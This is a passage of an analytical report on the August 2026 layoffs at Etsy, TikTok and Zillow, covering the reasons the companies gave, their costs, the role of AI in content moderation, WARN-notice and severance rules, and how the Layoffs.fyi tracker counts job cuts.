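Business was much worse then. Fortune (2023) reported that Silverman told staff gross merchandise sales had been "essentially flat since 2021" and Etsy was not on "a sustainable trajectory". The marketplace was still more than twice as large as in 2019, before the pandemic sent shoppers online. In his message to staff (Etsy, 2023), Silverman looked forward to "a leaner organization".

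| | December 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | About 225 | About 220 |
| Share of staff | 11% | 12% |
| Gross merchandise sales | Flat since 2021 | Up 7.5% in a year |
| Expected cost | $25–30 million | About $35 million |
| Cost per job | $111,000–133,000 | About $159,000 |
| Lower costs as a stated aim | Yes | No |

Etsy also restructured in 2023, when it moved its payments and order fulfilment teams into the product organisation under its chief product officer, Nick Daniel. In 2026, most of the layoffs were in product and engineering. The earlier changes may not have gone far enough, or they may have created some of the complexity that Patel Goyal wanted to remove. Etsy's public explanation does not cover the 2023 restructuring.

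The percentages imply that Etsy had just over 2,000 employees before the 2023 layoffs and about 1,800 afterwards. It had roughly 1,820 in August 2026. If both figures cover the same parts of the company, Etsy had hardly grown between the two rounds, so the new layoffs did not reverse a recent burst of hiring. Together, the two rounds cut about 445 jobs, more than a fifth of the 2023 workforce.

Silverman also said that saving money was not the objective when he reorganised Etsy in 2017, cutting jobs within weeks of becoming chief executive. He told Fortune (2017) that he wanted to focus on making Etsy a better place to shop. But Etsy had just reported a small quarterly loss, and a shareholder with 2% of the company had called for it to consider a sale, so he was also under pressure to improve its finances. Patel Goyal faced less obvious pressure in 2026.

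### Results since the layoffs

In its next results, on 28 October, Etsy reported that gross merchandise sales had risen 9% to $2.65 billion, $70 million above the top of its forecast range. Revenue rose almost 11% to $692.5 million. Reverb had dropped out of the comparison by then, so it did not distort that growth rate as it had in the second quarter.

Wahba reported that active buyers increased for the first time in two years and that the number of active sellers grew by the most since 2024. Patel Goyal could cite these figures as evidence that the layoffs had not damaged the business. But the figures came too soon to show that a smaller Etsy worked faster, because the reorganisation was due to finish only as the quarter ended.

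| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026, forecast in August | Q3 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross merchandise sales | $2.6 billion | $2.53–2.58 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 7.5% | 4–6% | 9% |
| Revenue | $668.3 million | – | $692.5 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $195.4 million | – | $210.4 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue | 29.2% | 28–30% | 30.4% |
| Running costs (revenue minus adjusted EBITDA) | $473 million | – | $482 million |
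| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 18.7% | – | 16.1% |

Profit figures in StockStory's *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) reports strong Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026) suggest that Etsy booked most of its restructuring charge in the third quarter, though the article does not list the charge. Severance reduces operating profit but not adjusted EBITDA, and the gap between the two grew from about $70 million in the second quarter to $99 million in the third. If the other items in that gap stayed about the same, Etsy booked roughly $29 million of the expected $35 million. The charge could be higher, because people who leave often give up shares they have not yet earned, which would have reduced stock compensation, another cost in the gap.

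The layoffs can explain only a small part of the $15 million rise in adjusted EBITDA from the second quarter to the third. At $150,000 a year per job, Etsy would have saved about $5 million by the end of September even if all 220 people had left the payroll on 5 August. Most of the increase must have come from higher sales.

Etsy's running costs rose by about $9 million, despite the smaller staff. Etsy may have begun to reinvest the savings, as it promised. But some costs, such as processing payments, rise when people buy more, and Etsy may also have spent more on advertising. The total does not show how much Etsy spent on new staff.

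The evidence is better on where Etsy was putting its effort. AI-generated listings had driven away some buyers and sellers, and in October Etsy tightened its rules on them. Most listings must now include at least one unedited photo of the product against a real background. Etsy was also using machine learning to improve search results and help find listings that broke its rules, and it had introduced an AI shopping assistant for more complicated searches. These projects match its August promises on machine learning and trust, though it may have started them before the layoffs.

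On the October call with analysts, Patel Goyal said AI would "fundamentally change how people discover and shop" (James, 2026, *Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity*). She also argued that human creativity would matter more as AI made products easier to copy. However, she was talking about what Etsy sells, so her remarks do not show how many people it will need to run the marketplace.

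Wahba and StockStory do not give a new headcount or say how many people Etsy has hired since August. The latest public figure is the company's estimate that about 1,600 people would remain. Its annual report, due in early 2027, should give its headcount at the end of December. If the number is well above 1,600, Etsy will have used some of the savings to hire, as Patel Goyal said it would.

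## What did TikTok cut, and what reasons did it give?

TikTok announced two layoffs in the United States in August 2026, each by a different employer. The first closed the Nashville office and cut all 250 jobs there, most of them probably in content moderation. The second cut 75 jobs in Bellevue, nearly all in the shopping business. TikTok explained each in a sentence or two and did not give AI as a reason for either. But in Dublin that summer, it planned to use AI to do part of the work of the people it was laying off.

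### The 250 jobs in Nashville

The figure of 250 comes from TikTok's notice to the state, which Asher summarised in a memo the same day. Outlook Business reported that a spokesperson, Zanna Crowley, confirmed the layoffs to The New York Times. Fast Company's list of that week's layoffs also gave TikTok's cut as 250 Nashville jobs, according to thenote.app's *Tech layoffs August update*. The IBTimes UK story of 8 August was therefore very likely about the same jobs.

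TikTok did not say what the 250 people did. Some were content moderators, and GeekWire reported that most of them were.

The joint venture that runs the US app said the closure would "streamline our operations" and organise its teams better for "long-term growth". A spokesperson added that the decision was specific to Nashville and would bring teams closer together, according to *TikTok to close Nashville office, lay off 250 employees*. TikTok laid off everyone in the office, so this can only refer to teams elsewhere. Unless TikTok does less moderation, it will need other offices, contractors or software to do the moderators' work, but it did not say which it would use.

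TikTok may also have closed the office because it was too big for its staff. In 2024 it leased 143,610 square feet in Nashville's Music Row district, roughly tripling its space in the city, and spent several million dollars fitting it out. That is about 570 square feet for each of the 250 workers, far more than most office workers have, so TikTok had probably planned for a much larger staff. Closing a half-empty office can save money, though TikTok may have to keep paying rent until the lease ends.

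Rob Enderle, an independent technology analyst, pointed instead to the change of ownership in January. He said new owners usually adjust staffing and that he expected layoffs at other TikTok offices in the US. His explanation fits the timing, but he based it on how new owners tend to act rather than on knowledge of this decision.

Political pressure is a less likely cause. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected to the office in 2024 because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, was Chinese, but by August 2026 ByteDance held only a minority stake in the company that ran it.

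### The 75 jobs in Bellevue

The Bellevue layoffs became public on 18 August, when TikTok filed its notice with Washington State, and more local outlets reported them the next day. GeekWire found that the list included anti-fraud and governance managers, staff who work with sellers and video creators, campaign managers, data scientists and software engineers.

TikTok called the layoffs "necessary" and gave restructuring as the main reason, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle tech job cuts continue as TikTok lays off 75 in Bellevue*. It also said they were unrelated to relocating or contracting out the work, whereas Zillow had said the opposite about some of its Washington layoffs. The only other explanation, reported in KIRO 7's *TikTok to lay off 75 Bellevue employees* (2026), was that TikTok regularly reviews its operations as its e-commerce business evolves, which could apply to almost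 any layoff.

The 75 job cuts in Bellevue are separate from the 250 in Nashville. The people did different work in a different state, and their last day was 19 October, two weeks after the Nashville office was due to close. GeekWire, KIRO 7 and FOX 13 Seattle all reported the two cuts separately. The final number in Bellevue may be lower than 75, because people who found another job within TikTok could stay.

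KIRO 7 reported that TikTok had about 1,628 employees in the Seattle region, so the company was cutting just under 5% of its local staff. The percentage for the shopping business alone must be higher, since not all of those employees work on it.

### Which company employed these workers?

The two groups worked for different companies because a 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban, and the new owners took over only part of the business. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the joint venture became responsible for protecting US users' data, securing the algorithm that recommends videos, and moderating content. TikTok's global business kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which it runs through its own US companies.

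TikTok divided its American staff along the same lines. In January some of them learned that they would work for TT Commerce & Global Services LLC, which ByteDance still owns, instead of the joint venture, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*. TT Commerce filed the Bellevue notice on TikTok letterhead and listed two ByteDance employees as contacts. The joint venture filed the Nashville notice.

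| | Nashville | Bellevue |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | TikTok USDS Joint Venture | TT Commerce & Global Services |
| ByteDance's stake in the employer | 19.9% | Remains under ByteDance ownership |
| Main work affected | Content moderation | TikTok Shop and global e-commerce |
| Jobs cut | 250 | 75 |
| Last day | 5 October | 19 October |

ByteDance thus kept the activities that bring in most of TikTok's money, while the joint venture took on expensive duties such as moderation and security. Fortune (2026) suggested that the joint venture's limited responsibilities might explain why the deal valued the US operations at only about $14 billion. Morningstar analysts had expected more than $50 billion.

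The companies are still closely connected. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the joint venture's seven-member board, and both companies use the TikTok name. They can also have offices in the same city. The data security division that later became the joint venture opened its own Bellevue office in 2025, according to Downtown Bellevue's *65 TikTok Shop Employees to Be Laid Off, Including Roles in Bellevue* (2025). A headline about "TikTok layoffs in Bellevue" could therefore refer to either company.

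Enderle had predicted more layoffs, and they followed at another US office within two weeks. But they were at a company that ByteDance had never sold, so the new investors' arrival does not explain them, at least not directly.

### Why TikTok disclosed so little

Unlike Etsy and Zillow, the joint venture and ByteDance are not listed on a US exchange. They do not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot see what the layoffs cost, what they will save or whether the business was making a profit.

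The companies' legal risks also differ, because a listed company that misleads investors may have to pay them, as Zillow agreed to do over its failed home-buying business. TikTok has no public shareholders in the US, so it doesn't have to justify its vague sentence about streamlining to them.

State notices provide only some of the missing information, because they are meant to warn workers and local officials, not to explain business decisions. Small cuts may not require a notice. In Ireland, unions accused TikTok in 2025 of dismissing people in "quiet" batches after a larger layoff, according to *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025) by Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions.

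The size of TikTok's workforce is uncertain. Entrepreneur put it at 7,000 in the US in May 2025, but that was before the January 2026 split, so the figure doesn't show how many people either employer has now.

### TikTok Shop missed its targets, then grew quickly

TikTok built its US shopping business near Seattle, close to Amazon, and hired some former Amazon employees. It wanted to increase US sales tenfold in 2024, to $17.5 billion, but had to lower that target drastically, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Execs Take Reins at US TikTok Shop as Sales Miss Goal* (2025). ByteDance then replaced some US-hired staff with managers connected to China. According to TechNode (2025), it hoped to repeat the success of shopping on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

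Mu Qing, one of the new leaders, took over the US shop in April 2025. The next month Mu told staff to work from home and wait for emails about "difficult decisions", according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Shop US Employees Told to Work From Home as Layoffs Loom* (2025). Mu wrote in the memo that the aim was to find "more efficient operating models for the team's long-term growth", as quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok to Lay Off US Employees in Response to Trumps Tariffs*. The joint venture also used the phrase "long-term growth" when it announced the Nashville closure 15 months later.

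Tariffs were hurting the shop at the time. US tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% in April. In early May, daily US sales by foreign sellers were down nearly 25% from a month before, Entrepreneur reported, citing staff who had spoken to Business Insider. Americans were spending about $32 million a day in the app. At that rate, annual sales would be $11.7 billion, a third less than the shop's original target for 2024.

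TikTok made three rounds of layoffs in its US e-commerce business between April and early July 2025, GeekWire reported. A July notice covered 65 jobs in Bellevue, 38 at TikTok Inc. and 27 at ByteDance Inc. These cuts may have been part of the third round. One of the 2025 rounds affected the team that protects buyers, sellers and creators on TikTok's shop, according to Outlook Business' *TikTok Lays Off More U.S. Employees Ahead of Potential Divestment*. The anti-fraud and governance managers on the 2026 list seem to have done similar work.

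TikTok reorganised the shop again in December 2025, after a very successful Black Friday week. It changed its global e-commerce product and data science teams, and Zhou Sheng, who led product and design, stepped aside. A company memo listed efficiency and closer collaboration on AI and other work among the aims, according to Briefly's *TikTok restructured its e-commerce product and data teams*, which reproduced a Business Insider report. This is the closest the shop's managers came to linking a reorganisation with AI, but they were describing how teams should work together, and the Bellevue layoffs came eight months later.

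The research firm EMARKETER's *TikTok Shop’s $23 billion surge is forcing big name brands to rethink* (September 2026) said TikTok Shop's rapid growth was attracting prestige retailers. If the $23 billion refers to a year of US sales, the shop had comfortably passed the target it missed in 2024. Weak sales are therefore a good explanation for the 2025 layoffs but not for those of August 2026.

TikTok kept expanding its shop after the Bellevue cuts. In November it was testing a paid membership that gave 1 million shoppers free shipping and special discounts, according to Moore (2026) in *TikTok Shop pilots paid membership*. US sales from Black Friday to Cyber Monday passed $1 billion, up more than 85% from a year earlier, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok Shop drove more than $1B in early holiday sales*. More than 10 million customers spent very roughly $100 each on average.

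Those sales don't show whether the layoffs helped or hurt, because TikTok probably did most of its holiday preparation before the 75 people left. They do make it unlikely that TikTok was retreating from online shopping in the US. It may have wanted fewer managers, different skills, or decisions made closer to ByteDance's teams in China. TikTok has given too little information for outsiders to tell which.

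### Where TikTok did link job cuts to AI

The link between TikTok's job cuts and AI has been clearest in content moderation, which the company calls trust and safety. Software can check a video on upload and send only the doubtful cases to a person, so better software can reduce the number of moderators a company needs. Nusca (2024) had already linked TikTok's layoffs to AI in October 2024, in *TikTok layoffs favor AI content moderation*.

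TikTok moderators lost jobs in several countries in 2025. In February, TikTok laid off trust and safety staff around the world in a restructuring (Ascott, 2025, *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*). In March, it notified the Irish government that about 300 jobs in Dublin were at risk, around a tenth of its staff in the country.

TikTok employed 400 people in Berlin, where it planned to give moderators' tasks to AI or outside contractors to make the work more efficient, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). Workers went on strike in July, and the union Verdi organised another strike in September.

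In August 2025, TikTok began a round of layoffs in the UK that threatened hundreds of jobs as the company moved towards automated moderation. StartupTalky's *TikTok Layoffs 2025* attributes this account to people inside the company who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. TikTok did not give an exact number. The reorganisation also affected South and Southeast Asia.

In July 2026 TikTok confirmed that it was reorganising trust and safety worldwide again and moving some of the work into a few main offices, according to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring*. Net Influencer reported that staff in Singapore and Indonesia also lost jobs.

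The Dublin part of this reorganisation is the best documented. On 1 July, TikTok emailed staff that it might restructure its AI data service team and move quality checks to other regional offices, according to the Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*. Most of the 667 roles at risk were in trust and safety. Others were in data labelling, a common step in training AI systems.

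In public, TikTok spoke only of "advancing platform safety through the latest technological innovations". In internal messages that The Irish Times saw, it said it would move some of the work to its offices in other countries, outsource some, and use AI or other automated tools for the rest, except for tasks given to people in the new Dublin posts. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) also listed AI and automation as part of the plan.

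One affected worker told The Irish Times that TikTok was using much more AI, but did not think it was the "primary driving factor". The worker also said the workload had fallen and managers did not expect it to rise again. AI could have caused some of that fall by handling more videos, but moving the work to another country could have done so too. The Dublin layoffs therefore come close to being AI-attributed, but TikTok named AI as one of several ways to do the work and gave efficiency and global priorities as its reasons.

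| Moderation cut | Jobs | What TikTok planned to do with the work |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2025 | Some of a staff of 400 | Give it to AI or contractors |
| UK, August 2025 | Hundreds at risk | Automate more of it, according to insiders |
| Dublin, July 2026 | About 300, after counting new posts | Use AI, contractors, other countries and new Dublin staff |
| Nashville, August 2026 | 250 | **Not disclosed** |

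The Nashville closure resembles these cuts in some ways, since many of the workers were moderators and the joint venture announced it about a month after TikTok said it was concentrating moderation in fewer places. But since January the joint venture, not TikTok's global business, has had the final say over moderation in the US. Its spokesperson described the closure as a decision about one office, not as part of the worldwide plan. The joint venture may have followed the same approach as TikTok elsewhere, and Chew's seat on its board makes that more plausible, but it has not said that AI will do any of the Nashville work.

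The Bellevue layoffs are less closely connected to these cuts. They mostly affected people who ran TikTok's shop, and they followed earlier layoffs in the same business. Some of the work, such as detecting fraud, is probably easier to automate than the rest, but TikTok did not say that it had automated that work.

On 15 September, about two weeks after people who had accepted the redundancy terms were due to leave, TikTok told Dublin staff at a meeting that it was planning more layoffs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026). Irish law required the company to consult staff before going ahead.

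## What notice and pay did the workers get?

TikTok had to consult its staff in Dublin before laying them off. US employers generally don't have to do this, but they often have to give two months' notice. The workers laid off by Zillow in Washington State and by TikTok in Nashville and Bellevue got 61 or 62 days' notice. Etsy promised at least 16 weeks of severance pay. New York asks employers whether automation contributed to a layoff, and none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices there by May 2026 had said it did.

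### Who must get a warning, and when

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act applies to employers with at least 100 employees. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025) summarises the Act's notice rules. An employer must give 60 days' written notice if it closes a site or unit where 50 or more full-time employees will lose their jobs, or if it lays off 500 or more people at one site within 30 days. A layoff of 50 to 499 people requires notice only if it affects at least 33% of the site's workforce, so a company could lay off 300 people from an office of 1,000 without giving notice under federal law.

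Washington's law, in force since 27 July 2025, is stricter. It has no 33% test and covers smaller employers, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026). With a few exceptions, it also bars employers from including anyone on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff.

New York requires covered employers to give 90 days' notice of layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains which employers and layoffs the rules cover.

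| | Federal | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | 50 or more full-time employees in the state | 50 or more full-time employees in the state |
| Layoffs covered | 500 at one site, or 50–499 if they are 33% of its staff | 50 within 30 days | 250, or 25 if they are 33% of the site's staff |
| Notice | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |

In Washington, the employer must write to the affected workers or their union, the state's employment department and a local elected official, such as the mayor. The state then offers the workers help with unemployment insurance, job hunting and retraining.

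An employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. For example, an employer that gave 20 days' notice instead of 60 could owe for the other 40. It can also face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. Severance might not reduce what it owes, because Washington law allows employers to deduct only "voluntary and unconditional" payments, and employers often make severance conditional on the worker giving up the right to sue.

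### Zillow's 62 days

On 4 August, Zillow told the 91 workers in Washington that their jobs would end on 5 October. It promised to continue their pay and benefits until then, GeekWire reported. Anyone who accepted another job at Zillow before that date would stay, so the final number of layoffs in the state may be lower than 91.

State law probably gave these workers a right to notice that federal law did not. Under the federal 33% test, a layoff of 91 people requires notice only if the site has about 275 staff or fewer, and Zillow's headquarters probably had more. TikTok's 75 layoffs in Bellevue likely fell short of the 33% test too. The Nashville closure was different because federal law covers the closure of any site with at least 50 full-time workers.

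### Why the notice covers only 91 of about 500 people

Zillow's notice covered workers at its Seattle headquarters and remote workers elsewhere in Washington. The other 400 or so worked in other states or possibly abroad, where Washington's law does not apply. If they were spread evenly over 40 states, each state would have about ten, too few to require a notice under any of the three laws in the table unless they counted towards a larger site.

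The federal law is harder to apply to remote staff because it counts employees by site. Federal regulations assign employees who work away from the company's offices to the site they are based at, get their assignments from or report to. A Zillow engineer working from home in Ohio might count towards Seattle if the team's managers were there. If the managers also worked from home, it would be less clear which site the engineer belonged to.

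Zillow laid off just over 500 people. If they all counted towards Seattle, the layoff would reach the federal threshold of 500 at one site, and everyone would be entitled to 60 days' notice. Zillow probably did not count them that way, because the Washington notice lists only people in that state. It may also have filed notices elsewhere.

Some employers group remote workers with an office in their layoff notices. In June 2026, Notions Marketing (2026), a company in Grand Rapids, Michigan, notified Minnesota officials of about 200 layoffs. Its letter covered the Grand Rapids site and "remote employees who support that operation".

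Washington's rules are not entirely clear on whether layoffs at different sites count together. Seyfarth says the state does not limit a mass layoff to one site, so an employer may have to add up layoffs at several. But the Washington Employment Security Department's instructions to employers, *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*, refer to 50 layoffs "at a single site". The department tells employers to report a layoff if in doubt, since there is no penalty for an unnecessary notice. Zillow avoided the problem by including its home workers.

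Public databases can omit these details. LayoffTracker's *Zillow Group* lists all 91 people at Zillow's Seattle location, though some worked from home elsewhere in the state. Someone who read only that entry could mistake a company-wide layoff of 500 for a local one of 91.

Zillow may have given the missing 400 the same two months as the others, whether or not the law required it.

### Did Zillow send some of the work elsewhere?

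Zillow said in its notice that some of the layoffs resulted from, or would lead to, "the relocation or contracting out of operations and/or employee positions". It had not mentioned this publicly. Washington law requires employers to state in the notice whether a mass layoff involves moving work or giving it to contractors, and Zillow's wording closely follows the law's.

Zillow could have answered no, as TikTok did in Bellevue, so its answer is good evidence that it expected someone else to do at least some of the work. The answer also complicates Zillow's public explanation that it was eliminating roles, because a company can cut a job and still pay a contractor, or an employee in a cheaper city, to do the same work.

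The sentence does not show how much work Zillow planned to move. "Some" could mean two jobs or 80. It is also unclear which jobs these were, whether the work would leave the US, and whether the same was true of the 400 or so layoffs outside Washington. Zillow's lawyers may also have chosen broad wording to make sure the notice met the legal requirements, even if only a few jobs were involved.

"Relocation" is an especially vague term at Zillow, where staff can work almost anywhere. It might mean cutting a job in Seattle and hiring someone who works from home in another state, rather than moving an office or factory, as the word usually suggests.

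### Severance

During the notice period, workers are still employees and receive their normal pay. Severance is extra money for people who lose their jobs, and federal law does not require employers to offer it.

Etsy offered at least 16 weeks' pay, with more for people who had worked there longer, and up to 12 months of healthcare support, McLymore reported. The minimum was also 16 weeks in December 2023, when Etsy added one week for each full year of service and offered a year of health cover, according to Retail Dive.

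Many people at Etsy probably received much more than the minimum of 16 weeks' pay in 2026. The company expected to spend about $159,000 for each job it cut, which would equal 16 weeks' pay only for someone earning more than $500,000 a year. Healthcare, other benefits and extra pay for long service would account for some of the difference. The total may also include wages Etsy paid during a notice period, or costs that weren't paid to the workers.

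Zillow's accounts suggest that it paid severance on top of the two months' notice. At the $150,000 a year that Zillow expected to save on each job, two months would cost about $25,000, but it expected restructuring costs of at least $118,000 a job. Even if part of that was for written-down assets, a good deal was probably left for severance.

TikTok promised its Nashville staff severance too. Their jobs officially ended on 5 October, so if TikTok kept them on the payroll after locking them out in August, they also received two months' pay without having to work.

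Employers usually ask workers to sign away legal claims in return for severance. WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026) reported in November that a bill in New York would guarantee workers time to consider such an agreement before signing and to change their minds afterward. This would most help people who need the money quickly and might otherwise sign without getting advice.

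### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. Employers that tick it must name the technology. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the change in January 2025, and New York was the first state to ask employers about this, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

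The National Law Review, a legal news site, reported that none of the 160 or more companies that filed notices in roughly the first year had blamed AI or automation. Giella (2026) also reported in December that no notice had done so in the year after the change, in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

Giella suggested that either AI was not driving the layoffs or employers were not reporting their reasons accurately. The second explanation is plausible because US employers were publicly citing AI for many job cuts in the same period. A company may want investors to hear that AI is making it more efficient, but it gains little by telling a labour department. An employer that cuts jobs to help pay for AI may also reasonably answer on the form that automation did not replace anyone.

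Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state makes clear what counts and whether employers have to answer.

Etsy, which is based in Brooklyn, may not have had to file a layoff notice in New York. Its 220 layoffs fell short of the state's threshold of 250. A smaller layoff can also require notice if it affects at least 33% of an office's staff. Even if all 220 people worked in Brooklyn, the layoffs would have reached that share only if the office had no more than about 660 staff. Etsy employed roughly 1,820 people in total.

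Etsy's timetable also suggests that it did not expect to give everyone 90 days' notice. It planned to finish most of the restructuring by 30 September, 56 days after it told staff. However, it might have considered the plan substantially complete while some of the workers it was laying off were still on the payroll.

Neither Etsy's Form 8-K nor news reports of the layoffs mention a New York notice, but Etsy may still have filed one. If it did, it probably left the box empty, since Patel Goyal had told staff that AI did not drive the cuts. Giella's count does not settle the question, because the year it covers may have ended before August 2026.

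### Proposals to make employers report AI layoffs

In January 2026, Senator Cooney introduced a bill in the New York State Senate to get fuller answers. *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would add AI disclosure to the state's WARN law instead of leaving it to a question on a form.

In June, the legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI had affected their workforce, including the number of workers it had displaced, jobs it had created and vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. The bill's sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it on 27 August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information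 Act* (2026).

The question about vacancies could matter because an employer can reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave, which a WARN notice would not show. Zillow, for example, cancelled planned hiring as well as cutting existing jobs, though it did not say AI was the reason.

Connecticut and California have gone further than New York's checkbox. Connecticut's rules on layoffs connected to AI or other technological change took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law does not change the size of layoff covered, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It takes effect in July 2027, after which the state must publish a quarterly summary of these job losses.

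Washington's instructions to employers do not include a question about AI, so Zillow and TikTok could complete their notices there without mentioning it.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would require companies and federal agencies nationwide to tell the Department of Labor about any layoffs linked to AI. The department would then publish the results. Three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, but it was still a bill in early December, Giella reported.

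Layoff notices don't cover people who keep their jobs but do different work because of AI, so even a complete count of layoffs would miss some of AI's effects. Experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) thought AI might change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment.

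## How much do these cuts weigh in the 2026 total?

Zillow and Etsy accounted for about 0.6% of the 125,759 tech workers that Layoffs.fyi had counted as laid off in 2026 by 6 August. Adding TikTok's Nashville office brings the share to 0.8%. A handful of much larger layoffs, led by Oracle's and Amazon's, make up most of the total. The claim that 2026 had already passed 2025 was less certain than it appeared in headlines, because the tracker's total then fell. By December 2026, however, the year's total was well ahead of 2025's.

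### The arithmetic behind the headline

IBTimes UK compared those 125,759 workers, at 264 companies, with 122,606 at 278 companies in all of 2025. The 2026 total was higher by 3,153 workers, or 2.6%. The average cut per company rose from about 441 jobs to about 476.

Zillow, Etsy and TikTok announced about 970 layoffs that week, less than a third of the 2026 total's lead over 2025, so without them the total would still have been higher, at about 124,800. Even with TikTok's later cuts in Bellevue and the 300 or so in Dublin, the three companies would account for only about 1% of the August total.

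### The largest layoffs

Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) listed the biggest cuts on the tracker at the start of September, when the total was 123,305.

| Company | Jobs cut in 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About 21,000 | 17% |
| Amazon | 17,267 | 14% |
| Dell | 11,000 | 9% |
| Meta | 10,400 | 8% |
| Microsoft | About 4,800 | 4% |
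| PayPal, Block and Cisco | About 4,000 or more each | 10% together |
| Zillow | 500 | 0.4% |
| Etsy | About 220 | 0.2% |
| 279 other companies | About 46,000 | 37% |

The first five companies made more than half of the cuts. Oracle cut 29 times as many jobs as Zillow and Etsy combined. The 279 companies in the last row averaged about 165 cuts each, so Zillow and Etsy both made larger cuts than most companies on the list.

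A company's share of the total depends heavily on its size. Oracle cut about 13% of its staff, according to *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* (McIntyre, 2026). Etsy cut a similar proportion, 12%, but its cuts barely affect the total.

Google's contribution to the total is harder to determine. In August, IBTimes UK named it alongside Zillow, TikTok and Etsy in a headline about companies cutting hundreds of jobs, but it is not among the largest cuts that Free Press Journal listed. In November, Google offered some employees "voluntary exit packages", McIntyre reported, citing Reuters. McIntyre called these layoffs, but people who accept a buyout have chosen to leave, so a layoff tracker may not include them. McIntyre also reported that Microsoft had offered buyouts to 60,000 employees. Adding all 60,000 to a total could overstate the cuts, because many of them may have turned the offer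 down.

### The count fell after the headline

On 2 September, four weeks after the figure in the headline, Free Press Journal reported a total of 123,305 job cuts at 289 companies. The tracker's count had risen by 25 companies but fallen by 2,454 workers, so its operator must have reduced or removed some earlier entries. The 2026 total's lead over 2025 had shrunk to 699 workers.

The corrected 2026 total probably had not passed 2025's by 6 August. If the 25 extra companies made their cuts after that date, an average of only 28 jobs each would account for the whole lead of 699. In that case, the total passed 2025's later in August and the headlines were premature.

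The correction also changes how much Zillow and Etsy mattered. Together they cut about 720 jobs, slightly more than the September lead, so without them 2026 would still have been about 20 workers behind 2025. Any other layoff of that size would have made the same difference. The average cut per company had also dropped to 427, below the 2025 figure, so the apparent rise from 441 to 476 no longer holds.

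The published totals don't show which entries changed, but Oracle's layoffs show how uncertain a large entry can be. In April, estimates ran as high as 30,000 (Mullick, 2026, *Major layoffs of 2026*), but by September the tracker's figure was close to 21,000. The difference of about 9,000 is almost three times the lead that made the news in August.

### How Layoffs.fyi counts

Roger Lee, a startup founder, created Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* in 2020 and asks readers to report anything missing. *AI Layoffs Tracker* lists the number of employees, the percentage of staff, the date and the source for layoffs that companies or the press have linked to AI. Relying on public reports makes the tracker quick to update, but it misses layoffs that no one makes public.

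Some companies never disclose how many jobs they cut. Mullick reported that Salesforce cut "fewer than 1,000" in February, which could mean 300 or 990. The tracker's 2025 figures suggest that such gaps are common. An earlier version of those figures listed 122,549 workers at 257 companies, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026). The later version has 21 more companies but only 57 more workers. Either most of the added companies had not disclosed a number, or Lee lowered other entries. Layoffs missing from the 2026 count would mean the year's total passed 2025's earlier than the tracker shows, while layoffs missing from the 2025 count would mean it happened later.

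Small layoffs can also go unreported. Many are too small to require a WARN notice, and reporters do not write about every notice that companies file. The missed layoffs could move the crossing in either direction too, depending on which year had more of them.

Using notices to fill the gaps can also count people twice, because a notice may cover part of a layoff the company has already announced. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January and soon after filed a notice for 2,200 in Washington State. Mullick lists them as two layoffs, but the 2,200 may be the Washington share of the 16,000, as Zillow's 91 were part of its 500. The tracker's 17,267 for Amazon is less than the two combined. Counting people twice in 2026 would make the crossing seem too early.

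The total also depends on what counts as a tech company. Besides software firms, the tracker includes the carmaker Lucid Motors, the food delivery company Zomato and the payment companies PayPal and Block. Leaving out PayPal and Block would remove about 8,000 workers from the 2026 total, enough to eliminate the August lead. But a fair comparison would also leave payment companies out of the 2025 total, which could restore some of the lead.

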